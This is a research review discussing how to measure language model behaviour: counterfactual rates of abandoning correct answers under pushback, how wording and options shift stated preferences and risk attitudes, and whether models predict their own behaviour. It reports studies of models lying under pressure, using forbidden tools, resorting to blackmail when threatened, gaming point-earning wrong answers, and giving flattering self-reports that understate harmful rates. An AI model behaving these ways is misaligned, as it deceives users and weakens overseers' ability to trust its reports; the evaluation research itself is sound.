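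Beckers therefore proposes that we take the chance at face value. If we had given the model a different prompt, the probability of each output would have been what it is when we give the model that prompt now. In symbols, with $x$ and $y$ for the actual prompt and output, $x^*$ and $y^*$ for the hypothetical ones, and $P^*$ for the probability of what would have happened:

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*)$$

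The actual output $y$ does not appear on the right, so it does not affect the result. Each token in a reply depends on all the text before it, so changing the prompt changes the conditions for every draw. The original reply only records how the draws went under the original prompt. The user who asked about a professor should then get the answer 30%, whatever the model actually replied. This method also works on commercial models whose sampling programs outsiders can't inspect.

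There are some good replies in defense of holding the noise fixed. Chatzi and colleagues run the program they describe, so the noise in their system is an actual list of stored numbers. We also hold chance events fixed in ordinary speech, as with the declined bet on a coin, where we assume that betting would not have affected the toss. If the program draws its noise independently of the prompt, the two cases look alike. But most models run on programs that nobody has set up this way, and for them the analogy depends on there having been a separate "toss" that could have stayed the same, which Beckers denies.

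The noise-fixing methods are also useful when someone wants a changed text that stays close to the original. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to adjust how closely generated variants of student writing match the original. Beckers accepts such uses but describes them as adding a preference for closeness on top of the plain rates. In an earlier version of the paper, Beckers (2025) calls the two approaches complementary. The preference is unhelpful for someone looking for small prompt changes that make a large difference to the output, because it hides those cases.

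Beckers also shows how to get stability without hidden noise, by taking the plain probabilities for the new prompt and excluding the outputs that would violate stability. This avoids some odd side effects of Gumbel-max. In an example with three possible outputs, Gumbel-max gives one of them a probability of 65% instead of its plain rate of 60%, though stability doesn't require the difference. But Beckers's method has an odd side effect of its own, which appears when we compare the answers to "Would it have given way to a professor?"

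| Method | If it kept its answer after plain pushback | If it gave way after plain pushback | Average over all occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 26% | 100% | 30% |
| The program with reversed cut-offs | 32% | 0% | 30% |
| Beckers's plain proposal | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Beckers's proposal with stability added | 30% | 100% | 33.5% |

The last column averages the two cases, weighted by how often they occur (95% and 5%). The average should be 30%, because the model gives way to professors 30% of the time. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) requires every well-defined method to pass this check. Beckers's plain proposal passes, but the version with stability added does not. Beckers could reply that the stability restriction is a deliberate bias, so its figures need not average to 30%, but then they are no longer consistent as probabilities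 of what would have happened.

The plain proposal seems right for someone who wants to know how a model behaves, because it uses only probabilities that anyone with access to the model can estimate. A claim that this particular reply would have flipped requires a further assumption about the sampling program. That assumption can be true if the program recorded its noise, but otherwise the choice among the first three rows is a matter of convention.

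### When the model acts in an environment

Holding things fixed is more natural when some of the randomness comes from outside the model. In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) study a language model agent that configures a mobile phone network on an operator's instructions. If the operator asks what would have happened with a different instruction, the network traffic that day should stay the same, since the wording of the instruction didn't cause it. Nobody recorded all such conditions, so the method infers them from the observed results and replays them in a simplified simulator, together with the agent's own randomness.

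Over 100 test cases, the method's average error in predicted data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh run of the full system. The comparison favours the method somewhat, because Farzaneh and colleagues defined the correct answer as a rerun with the same random seed. The result still suggests that a fresh run can answer a question about a particular day poorly when that day's conditions were unusual and the run replaces them with typical ones. It doesn't settle whether an agent's token noise should stay fixed.

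Replaying the noise token by token works badly for the agent's own choices. Pona and colleagues give the example of a text adventure in which an agent meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. We want to know what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion and options 1 and 3 are cautious. Reusing the noise that produced the first "2" makes another "2" more likely, so the agent's cautious choice with the bear raises the estimated probability that it would have been reckless with the lion.

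The same problem arises when the running example is set in a multiple-choice exam. Suppose the model correctly answers "B" and sticks to it under plain pushback. In the hypothetical exchange, the options are reordered, and "B" is now the wrong answer that the user is pressing for. Carrying over the noise for "B" makes the model look more likely to give way because it stood firm in the original exchange. Free text poses a different problem, because carrying over the noise preserves little of what the reply meant.

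Abstract counterfactuals carry over the meaning of the action instead. The user chooses a category, such as cautious or courageous, or has another model find suitable categories. The method then takes three steps:

1. It classifies the observed action and infers what noise, at the level of categories, would fit that observation.
2. It uses this noise to predict the category of the action in the new situation.
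3. It turns the prediction back into actions, keeping the model's usual preferences among actions of the same category.

For instance, using invented numbers, suppose the agent normally chooses options 1, 2 and 3 in the jungle with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and the second step gives a 90% chance of caution. The two cautious options split that 90% in their usual ratio of three to two, so option 1 gets 54% and option 3 gets 36%, while option 2, facing the lion, gets the remaining 10%. The method doesn't require the noise behind individual tokens, so it works with models that outsiders can only query.

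Pona and colleagues compared counterfactuals based on token-level noise with abstract counterfactuals, using 250 short biographies. They altered GPT-2 XL, an older model, so that it wrote biographies more typical of women than of men. They then asked how each original text would have read if the altered model had written it. The most likely profession differed from the original in 40% of cases with token-level noise and 4% with abstract counterfactuals. In a separate test, they changed one word in Reddit comments and had Llama-3.2-1B continue them. The most likely emotion in the continuation changed in 37% of cases with token-level noise and 5% with abstract counterfactuals.

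These results show that the method preserves the chosen category, as it was built to do, but not that the altered model "really" would have kept the profession. If the alteration made the model associate some professions with women, a change of profession might be the correct answer. Whoever uses the method also has to choose categories that are neither too broad nor too narrow. In the bear example, we could classify actions by whether the agent stays put or moves, and hiding from the bear would then suggest something different about the lion.

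### Facts and choices

The choice of categories also affects the simple rate formula, through $A$. If the model replies "You may be right, but I still think it's B", someone has to decide whether it has abandoned its answer. Once we fix the act, the model's weights and settings, and one complete context, the probability of the act is a fact. Mentioning a possibility can change that probability only if the mention is part of the text the model reads. If we also fix $D$ and $w$, the overall rate is a fact too.

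Two testers who report rates of 5% and 38% may therefore agree about everything the model does. They can resolve the difference by saying which contexts they had in mind, but not by running the model more often. If they instead disagree about how often the model gives way after a long friendly conversation, they can test that by running the conversation. The choice of $D$ and $w$ can still be bad, for example when a developer publishes the rate for plain pushback as a forecast for users who mostly argue at length.

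An unqualified "I would keep it" also doesn't specify how often the model can give way before the answer is false. Asking the model for a percentage solves this problem but not the others. "About 5%" is correct for plain pushback but far too low for the equal mix, so a tester must decide which contexts the question covers before marking the answer right or wrong.

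## How wording and offered options change the answer

Suppose a tester asks a model, "If a user pushed back on your correct answer, would you abandon it?" The tester can require a yes or no, add "it depends" as an option, or put other text before the question. Each of these choices can change the answer, even though the model's weights stay the same.

A model's answer may change for at least three reasons. The wording may have changed the question, so that both answers can be correct, as they can on von Fintel's account when someone mentions a new possibility. The question may have stayed the same while irrelevant text swayed the model. Or the model may have had no settled preference, so a small detail determined its answer. Clearer wording helps if the question was ambiguous, and removing irrelevant text helps if it swayed the model, but better wording won't reveal a settled preference if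 the model has none.

### Allowing neutral answers

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others when a four-point scale with no midpoint forced it to choose, but consistently valued them equally on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied the effect of neutral options in 24 models. They compared stated preferences (what a model says it values) with revealed preferences (what its choices in concrete cases show). To measure stated preferences, they took pairs from a set of 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and asked which value should generally take priority when the two conflict. To measure revealed preferences, they described 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it and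 a loss for the values behind the other action.

Both methods rank the 16 values. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between value $i$'s positions in the two rankings and $n$ is 16. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings score about 0.

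In the forced-choice design, the model must pick one of two values or actions. In the expanded-choice design, it can also answer that they are equal or that it depends.

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded | Forced | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

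At a correlation of 0.2, a value's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about six places, which is little better than chance. At 0.7, they differ by three to four places.

The models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the abstract comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers before ranking the values, so the correlation uses only the abstract answers in which a model chose one value over another. Each model answered 1,200 abstract questions (240 ordered pairs in five wordings), so one that is neutral 90% of the time leaves only 120 answers for ranking 16 values. A value that wins its only decided comparison has a win rate of 100% and ranks above a value that won 90 out of 100. The rise to 0.7 suggests that when the Llama model states a general priority, its forced choices tend to follow it. The rise is much weaker evidence about the pairs on which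 the model stayed neutral.

The drop in the last row is also hard to interpret. It could mean that models choose against their stated values, but it could also occur because a ranking based on a few leftover choices is unreliable. Mahajan and colleagues recommend including neutrality in the analysis instead of discarding it. Their comparison excludes models that were neutral more than 99% of the time.

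They take neutral answers to indicate uncertainty or indifference, but "it depends" can also be the correct answer to an abstract question. A model might favour privacy in every case about medical records and safety in every case about weapons, without having a general preference between the two. In the running example, "it depends on what the user says" may be more accurate than either yes or no. This explanation is less convincing for detailed dilemmas, which give the model more of the relevant facts, and some versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral in nearly all of those too.

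### Neutral answers can hide a preference

A model that declines to choose may still have a preference. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions about gender with too little information for a correct answer, and offered "Prefer not to answer" as a third option. In one test, they asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to have produced a toxic sentence. GPT-OSS-120B declined to answer 48% of the time. Its remaining answers were more one-sided than when it had to choose a man or a woman, with the gap between the two rising from 84.8 to 99.8 percentage points.

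Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that a neutral option has only a marginal effect on the answers that remain, but their figures are more mixed. On BBQ, a stereotype benchmark, the gap shrank by more than five points for nine of the ten models.

They also looked at cases where a model claimed to pick at random. They swapped the two options and checked whether the model picked the same person again, which would happen half the time if the picks were random. In 45 of 50 combinations of model and benchmark, the model picked the same person more than 55% of the time, so these self-reports of choosing at random were usually wrong.

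A definite answer doesn't show that the model has a definite preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models selection problems with a "none of the above" option. No model chose that option when a solution existed. When there was no solution, GPT-5.2 chose it 61% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 3% of the time.

### Order and the habit of saying no

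*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) found that models leaned towards "no" on plain yes-or-no questions in every combination of model and language. Negative wording reversed this lean in 19 of the 48 combinations. Models also leaned separately towards the option listed second and towards the term that the question named, so swapping the order of the options removes only part of the bias.

A model may answer "no" to "Would you abandon it?" partly because it tends to say no. A tester can check by also asking "Would you keep it?" If the model says no to both, at least one of the answers does not reliably predict what it would do.

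The order of the options can bias a model towards or against the first one. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models chose among three products, and listing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found a bias towards the first option in all but one of its open-weight models. Averaging over both orders cancels this bias in the overall rate, but a user who asks once still gets an answer that depends on the order.

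Adding an option that a model almost never picks can still change the odds between the other options. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested a commercial service that classifies text and gives a probability for each label. They added a label from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet the odds between the two main labels typically shifted by a factor of about 1.2. The service wasn't answering questions about itself, but the result suggests being careful when interpreting a probability without knowing which options were offered.

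### One gamble in many wordings

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tested how much rewording affects a model's attitude to risk. The model chooses between a guaranteed number of game points, called tokens, and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The guaranteed amount varies from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faces each amount 50 times.

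The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the model would pick either option half the time. To estimate it, Mikaelson and colleagues fit a curve to the choices:

$$P(\text{sure} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x)}}, \qquad CE = -\frac{\beta_0}{\beta_1}$$

Here $x$ is the sure amount, and the certainty equivalent $CE$ is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates risk aversion. A model that gambles when offered a sure 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10 has a certainty equivalent of about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral here.

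The prompt varied in two main ways. The 37 structural variants present the same information differently, for example as "5 in 10 times" instead of 50%, as a table, or in the style of a legal contract or a detective novel. The 31 semantic variants are the original prompt and versions of it with added text, such as "My poker group will see your answer" or "It is a Tuesday". Other tests changed the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw all the sure amounts together.

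| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated runs) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Structural variants | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Semantic variants | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Together or separate | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

All figures are in tokens, and larger ones mean less stability. The row for repeated runs gives a standard deviation. The other rows give the largest difference between certainty equivalents, after leaving out the most variable fifth of the structural and semantic variants. Claude Opus 5 is the least stable of the four on every measure. (The text of the study calls it the most stable, which its own figures contradict.)

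The semantic variants add different kinds of text. "It is a Tuesday" gives no reason to choose differently, so a shift would suggest that the model was swayed by irrelevant text or had no settled preference. But another variant adds that the tokens convert into computing credits for the model, which could be a good reason to choose the safer option. The table combines these variants, so it doesn't show how much of Opus 5's 0.907 came from irrelevant text.

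Mikaelson and colleagues also ran 15 OpenAI models from five generations on the tests that keep the wording unchanged. Newer models were generally more stable, with some exceptions among the smaller ones. Newer models were also more risk-neutral. The certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

The two trends may have the same cause. If a model calculates each option's average payoff and picks the larger one, changing the tone or order won't affect its answer. Earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when the prompt made this calculation easier, by showing all the amounts together or asking for reasoning. So a stable answer may show only that the model applies a simple rule to this kind of problem.

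### From bare bets to realistic cases

GPT-5.6 Sol was stable on the 20-token gamble, but not on every gamble. It was risk-neutral when the average payoff was $10, but when the average was $10 million, it accepted a sure amount about 8% lower. Mikaelson and colleagues distinguish stability under changes that shouldn't matter from consistency across larger changes that might. Inconsistency can be reasonable, since losing a pension matters more than losing ten dollars.

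To test consistency, they gave each model 13 realistic cases, including decisions about medicine, crops, investments and the model's own autonomy. They compared its choices with those it made in purely numerical gambles of similar size and spread.

Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than its numerical baseline in nine of the 13 cases. In one, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or gamble on being allowed 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14 and wrote that autonomy wasn't the right thing to maximise. When the guaranteed number was 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared it with the gamble's average of 45 and chose the gamble. These two models and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from their baselines only in the investment case, and Claude Sonnet 5 never did.

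The best explanation for Opus 5's caution about autonomy is that the question changed. A bare bet is only about how many tokens to risk, while the autonomy case is also about whether more autonomy is good. But as Mikaelson and colleagues warn, Opus 5's written reasons may not have caused its choice.

The bare bet was a better guide to the realistic cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 than for their predecessors, perhaps because the newer models more often treated both as arithmetic. The realistic setting shifted GPT-4o in 10 of 21 tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 13, although most of these tests were the realistic cases and the rest were token games. In written reasoning coded by other models, the newer models more often ignored the scenario altogether. The increase was largest in the GPT family, from 35% of replies to 93%. A tester concerned only with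 stability would count this as an improvement, but a fund manager might want the model to consider that the money belongs to retired teachers.

In some further cases, the stability of a risk-averse answer depended on whether the low outcome had a stated consequence. If it triggered one, such as a bridge closing, rewording hardly changed the choice. If it was just less of something, rewording shifted the certainty equivalent by 15% to 24% of the range between the best and worst payoffs. In some cases, including one about farm policy, most of the instability came from adding an instruction to maximise a particular quantity. That instruction specifies the purpose of the choice, so at least part of this instability comes from asking a different question.

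Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, often refused to answer, and how often depended on the order of the options. It refused the autonomy case 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, though the order doesn't plausibly change the question. Mikaelson and colleagues trace the refusals to a safety filter, which gave no reason, so the refusals may not tell us much about the model's attitude to autonomy.

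### The same outcomes as gains or losses

Older models are less stable when a choice concerns lives or property. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) asked models to choose between a safe option that saves 200 of 600 people and a gamble that saves either everyone or no one. Other prompts described the same safe option as 400 certain deaths. They also tested versions about money, equipment and wildfire. All six models answered without a reasoning step.

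The models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the prompt mentioned losses. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 100% to 38%, and for Llama 4 Maverick from 84% to 5%.

This may be a consistent preference rather than sway, even though the outcomes are meant to be identical. "200 people are saved" can mean that at least 200 are saved, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 die. On those readings, the safe option is better in the first version than in the second.

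Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read up to four short cards about the options before choosing. With two cards, the gap was smaller for every model, and GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4 with four cards. The cards may have narrowed the gap by clearing up an ambiguity, since some of them restated the outcomes in both kinds of wording. But they also gave new reasons to avoid the gamble, so they could have settled a preference that wasn't yet firm. GPT-4o-mini fits neither explanation well, since its gap was 60 points with no cards and 66 with four.

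*More or Less Wrong* (2025) asked models to compare numbers and found that words like "more" and "less" shifted their answers in predictable directions. These comparisons have correct answers, so the lack of a settled preference can't explain the errors. A model could still misread the question, and *FramingQA* (2026) points out that wording can change how a model interprets its task.

### Text from an earlier turn

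Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, put a passage in an earlier message and left the question unchanged. Their first test used 24 workplace decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. The passage described either failures, such as defects and delays, or things going well.

With no passage, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option about 41% of the time. That rate fell below 1% after a report of failures and rose to about 83% after a report of success. GPT-5.6 Sol went from about 50% to below 1% after reports of failures, yet its certainty equivalent didn't change when Mikaelson and colleagues added sentences to the token gamble. A model's stability on a problem with an easy calculation is therefore poor evidence that it will be stable on one that calls for judgement.

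A report of failures might be a good reason for caution, so Zheng and colleagues also ran tests where the passage should not affect the answer. Five open-weight models had to find the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Each question followed a review of the packaging, appearance or some other feature not on the list. Reviews meant to favour the wrong product more than doubled the probability the models gave it.

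Praising the wrong product raised the probability of the model choosing it by 19 percentage points, and criticising it raised that probability by 17. Most of the effect came from simply mentioning the product. The best explanation is that the mention swayed the model. Making a possibility salient can sometimes change which answer is correct, but here the rule and the product details determine the correct answer.

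For the running example, this means a story about an assistant giving in could make a model more likely to say it would give in, even if the story criticises the assistant. None of these studies tested this, and the product results may not carry over to questions about the model itself.

### Telling the explanations apart

The remaining explanation is that the model has no settled preference. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for evidence of this by asking seven models to choose between pairs of items many times. If a model has one ranking and adds independent random noise to each item's score, its choices must follow a rule. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability of choosing A over B:

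$$\text{if } p_{AB} \ge \tfrac{1}{2} \text{ and } p_{BC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \text{ then } p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$$

The models broke this rule more often than noise could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. In questions about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

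Such a cycle can arise if each answer comes from one of several rankings. Suppose a model uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time, although each ranking is consistent. Chawla and colleagues found that mixtures of rankings often predicted models' choices better than a single ranking did. But it also took several rankings to predict some models' answers about the half-lives of isotopes, which have correct answers. The mixture may therefore reflect poor knowledge or guessing as well as competing values.

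An experiment could separate the three explanations by combining these methods. The tester would ask the pushback question many times with no added text, with a neutral sentence, and with an irrelevant story about someone giving in, then repeat this with the pushback written out in full. The tester would also ask both "Would you abandon it?" and "Would you keep it?"

| Explanation | Repeated answers without the story | Story before the short question | Story before the full description |
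|---|---|---|---|
| The wording changed the question | Mostly the same | Answer shifts | Little or no shift |
| Irrelevant text swayed the model | Mostly the same | Answer shifts | Answer still shifts |
| No settled preference | Divided, or changed by a neutral sentence | Answer may shift | Divided, unless the added details settle it |

The repeated answers are essential because a full description can make the answers agree either by removing an ambiguity or by giving an undecided model something to decide on. The explanations can also overlap. Huang and Zhang found that an opposing opinion moved Claude Sonnet 5 most where its repeated answers were most divided, which suggests that a model is easier to sway when its preference is weak.

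None of these experiments includes all the steps. Zheng and colleagues isolated sway with their product test, and Chawla and colleagues showed that a single noisy ranking is not enough, but they used different models and questions. Mikaelson and colleagues included neutral sentences as controls but combined them with other additions in their main results. The full design for the pushback question has 12 conditions, so running each 100 times would take 1,200 short prompts, as many as Mahajan and colleagues used per model for their abstract comparisons.

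## Whether the answer is about the model that gives it

A model may give the same answer every time, however the question is worded, without that answer being about the model itself. For example, a model may answer "I would keep my answer" because it learned from its training text that good assistants stick to correct answers, and other models with similar training would answer the same way. Blandfort and Pawar split repeated self-predictions into two halves and found that the halves agreed at 0.8 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the predictions were a poor guide to how the models behaved.

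People have special access to some facts about themselves but not to others. You can tell whether you have a headache without asking anyone, but a colleague who has logged your arrival times may be better than you at predicting whether you will be late tomorrow. A model has privileged self-access if it has information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural records lacks. Any test of this needs an observer for comparison, and experiments have led to different conclusions partly because they used different observers.

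### Models trained to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind on models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B. They asked each model about properties of its own answers, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. The models had to reply at once, without written reasoning. At first they did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The experiment then had four steps:

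1. Run a model on prompts from six datasets and record properties of its answers.
2. Fine-tune the model on 30,000 examples that pair a hypothetical question with the correct property.
3. Fine-tune a second model on the same number and mix of examples about the first model.
4. Test how well both predict the first model on six other datasets.

Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on records of Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was the stronger model overall, so general ability can't explain the 17-point gap. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

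Two further results are harder to explain by memorised facts. The training examples contained only each model's most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about the alternatives. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is then "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated model would predict "a" with 70% probability. On a task like this, self-training reduced Llama's average deviation from the correct probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while cross-training only reached 21.3. The effect was weaker for Llama on other properties.

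Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. This changed its answers to other prompts. On prompts where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

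### A hypothetical or a rephrasing

One objection is that training may teach a model to ignore the words "if you were asked". A trained model might treat the question "If you were asked for the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji, what would the third letter of your response be?" as "What is the third letter of the next country after Laos, Peru, Fiji?" It would work out "Honduras" internally and output "n". This process doesn't require the model to represent itself. It is a two-step problem, like naming the mother of the 42nd US president, which requires first identifying Bill Clinton. The model would still do better at this than an outsider, because the same weights would work out the country both times.

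Binder and colleagues reply that the hypothetical is more than a rephrasing, because "n" is a different output from "Honduras" and the model needs an extra step to produce it. They also point out that untrained models do badly, which would be surprising if the two questions were obviously the same. The objector can answer that training teaches a model to ignore the hypothetical's opening words.

The two sides disagree less about the mechanism than about what to call it, since silently working out "Honduras" is much like the internal simulation that Binder and colleagues suggest. This process can count as introspection under their definition, which only requires a model to correctly report a fact about itself that a stronger model, given the first model's training data, fails to report. It can also be informative, such as when the hidden answer shows that the model would choose profit over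 a customer's interests.

If the skill depends on silently working out an answer, it should fail when there is no single short answer to work out. Binder and colleagues found roughly this. Their models struggled to name the main character of a story they would write, and training didn't consistently improve their results on more distant tests of self-knowledge. The models also failed to detect when opinions in a prompt had biased their own answers. That task is close to the pushback question, "If a user pushed back on your correct answer, would you abandon it?", which doesn't even specify the answer being disputed.

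### Similar models predict each other too

Another objection to the choice of observer is that Llama might predict Llama better than GPT-4o does just because it resembles Llama more. Suppose we split a set of measurements into two random halves and fit a straight line and a curve to each half. The two lines will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a curve, so one line is a good predictor of the other, even though lines have no insight into each other.

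Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this. They tested 21 open models without any special training, including versions that differed only in the random numbers used to initialise them. They took pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps" and measured each model's preference directly, from the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

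$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Researchers asked a model which of two sentences was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its replies should match those probabilities better than they match a very similar model's.

The models' replies to grammar questions matched their own probabilities only weakly, with a correlation of at most 0.25, and matched those of closely related models about as well. After adjusting for how similar two models were, a model's replies matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The result was the same when models chose the next word in a text, even when the text was a random string of words and no correct answer could make the models agree. The models usually answered the grammar questions correctly, so they had not simply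 misunderstood them.

Song and colleagues suggest that unequal similarity between models might explain Binder and colleagues' result, but they don't refute it. They tested only models that hadn't been trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before that training. A stricter test would train a model very similar to Llama on records of Llama's behavior. If that model predicted Llama as well as Llama predicts itself, Llama's advantage over GPT-4o would come from similarity.

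### Taking "you" out of the question

An easier control is a generic-subject question, which asks what capable AI agents in general would do instead of what "you" would do. If a model has useful information about itself, its answers about "you" should predict its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general.

Blandfort and Pawar made this comparison across nine tests. Besides pushback, these cover exam accuracy, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, demographic bias in decisions such as loans, lying under pressure, and using forbidden tools. Two tests come from an airline customer service simulation, where an agent can break the rules or pass the customer to a human. The last test measures whether an agent resorts to acts like blackmail when something threatens its goals or operation.

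The study has twelve entries from six developers. Six are small or mid-size models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions based on the development data, then scored the held-back test data once. Nine predictions held, one held partly, and three failed.

The figures below are correlations with the measured rates of the model in question.

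| Source of the prediction | Average over tests | Pushback |
|---|---|---|
| **Given a description of the situation** | | |
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| **Given the model's measured rates in other conditions** | | |
| The model, about itself | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| **Given the exact test questions** | | |
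| The model, about itself | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Other models, about themselves | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| **Without asking any model** | | |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.67 |

More information improves the predictions, but asking about "you" does not. With the exact test questions, the version that asked about "you" scored 0.03 lower than the generic one (95% confidence interval from 0.10 lower to 0.03 higher), so any advantage from asking about "you" is probably small.

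The 0.35 figure for other models' answers makes self-prediction look worse than it is, because it comes from an average over several models, which cancels some of their individual errors. Comparing single models is fairer. Each model's predictions correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25, a difference of only 0.02.

The 0.53 in the last row is not a standard that self-reports have to meet either, because it requires running other models on the same test. Blandfort and Pawar use it to estimate how much there is for a model to know about itself in particular. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows, then the share of reliable variation specific to that model is roughly

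$$1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

For example, if other models' behaviour predicts a model's behaviour with a correlation of 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to that model. For exam accuracy, the estimated share was only 4%, because models largely find the same subjects hard. A failure of self-knowledge on exam accuracy therefore means little, since almost nothing about each model's accuracy was distinctive. For breaking the airline's rules, the share was about 97%, yet self-reports had a correlation of only 0.01 with behaviour.

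Pushback falls in between and provides one of the few hints of self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar accounted for other models' behaviour, self-predictions from the exact questions still correlated at 0.21 with the model's tendency to give way. This could come from the model's knowledge of its own habits, or from noticing something in the questions that affects many models, including some outside the group tested. The hint is weak because the generic question predicted pushback better overall.

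The description of the situation also used the word "you", so a model answering the generic question might still have imagined itself in that situation. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by rewriting the descriptions in the third person. With the exact questions, every combination of wording scored between 0.32 and 0.38 on the development data. The most impersonal version scored highest, but not by a reliable margin.

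Models also did no better with their own records. In a separate test, each of the six smaller models read the measured history of every model in the group and predicted the rest of that model's behaviour. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own history and 0.25 when it read another's. A log of past behaviour is useful, but apparently no more useful to the model it describes than to other models.

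### The flattering shift

Models predict different rates when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves when given only a description of the test, and 9 points lower when given the exact questions. On exam accuracy, they predicted 7 points higher for themselves from a description, so they don't simply choose lower numbers for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is descriptive and doesn't confirm an earlier prediction.

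Using the generic question to remove the flattery does not always make the answer more accurate. On the pushback test, self-reports were 8 points too low on average, and generic answers were 5 points too high. On the test that rewards wrong answers with points, self-reports were only 2 points too low, while generic answers were 31 points too high. Across all nine tests, the average size of the error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for generic answers. Generic answers err less in one direction, which matters to someone worried about understated harm, but they aren't a precise correction.

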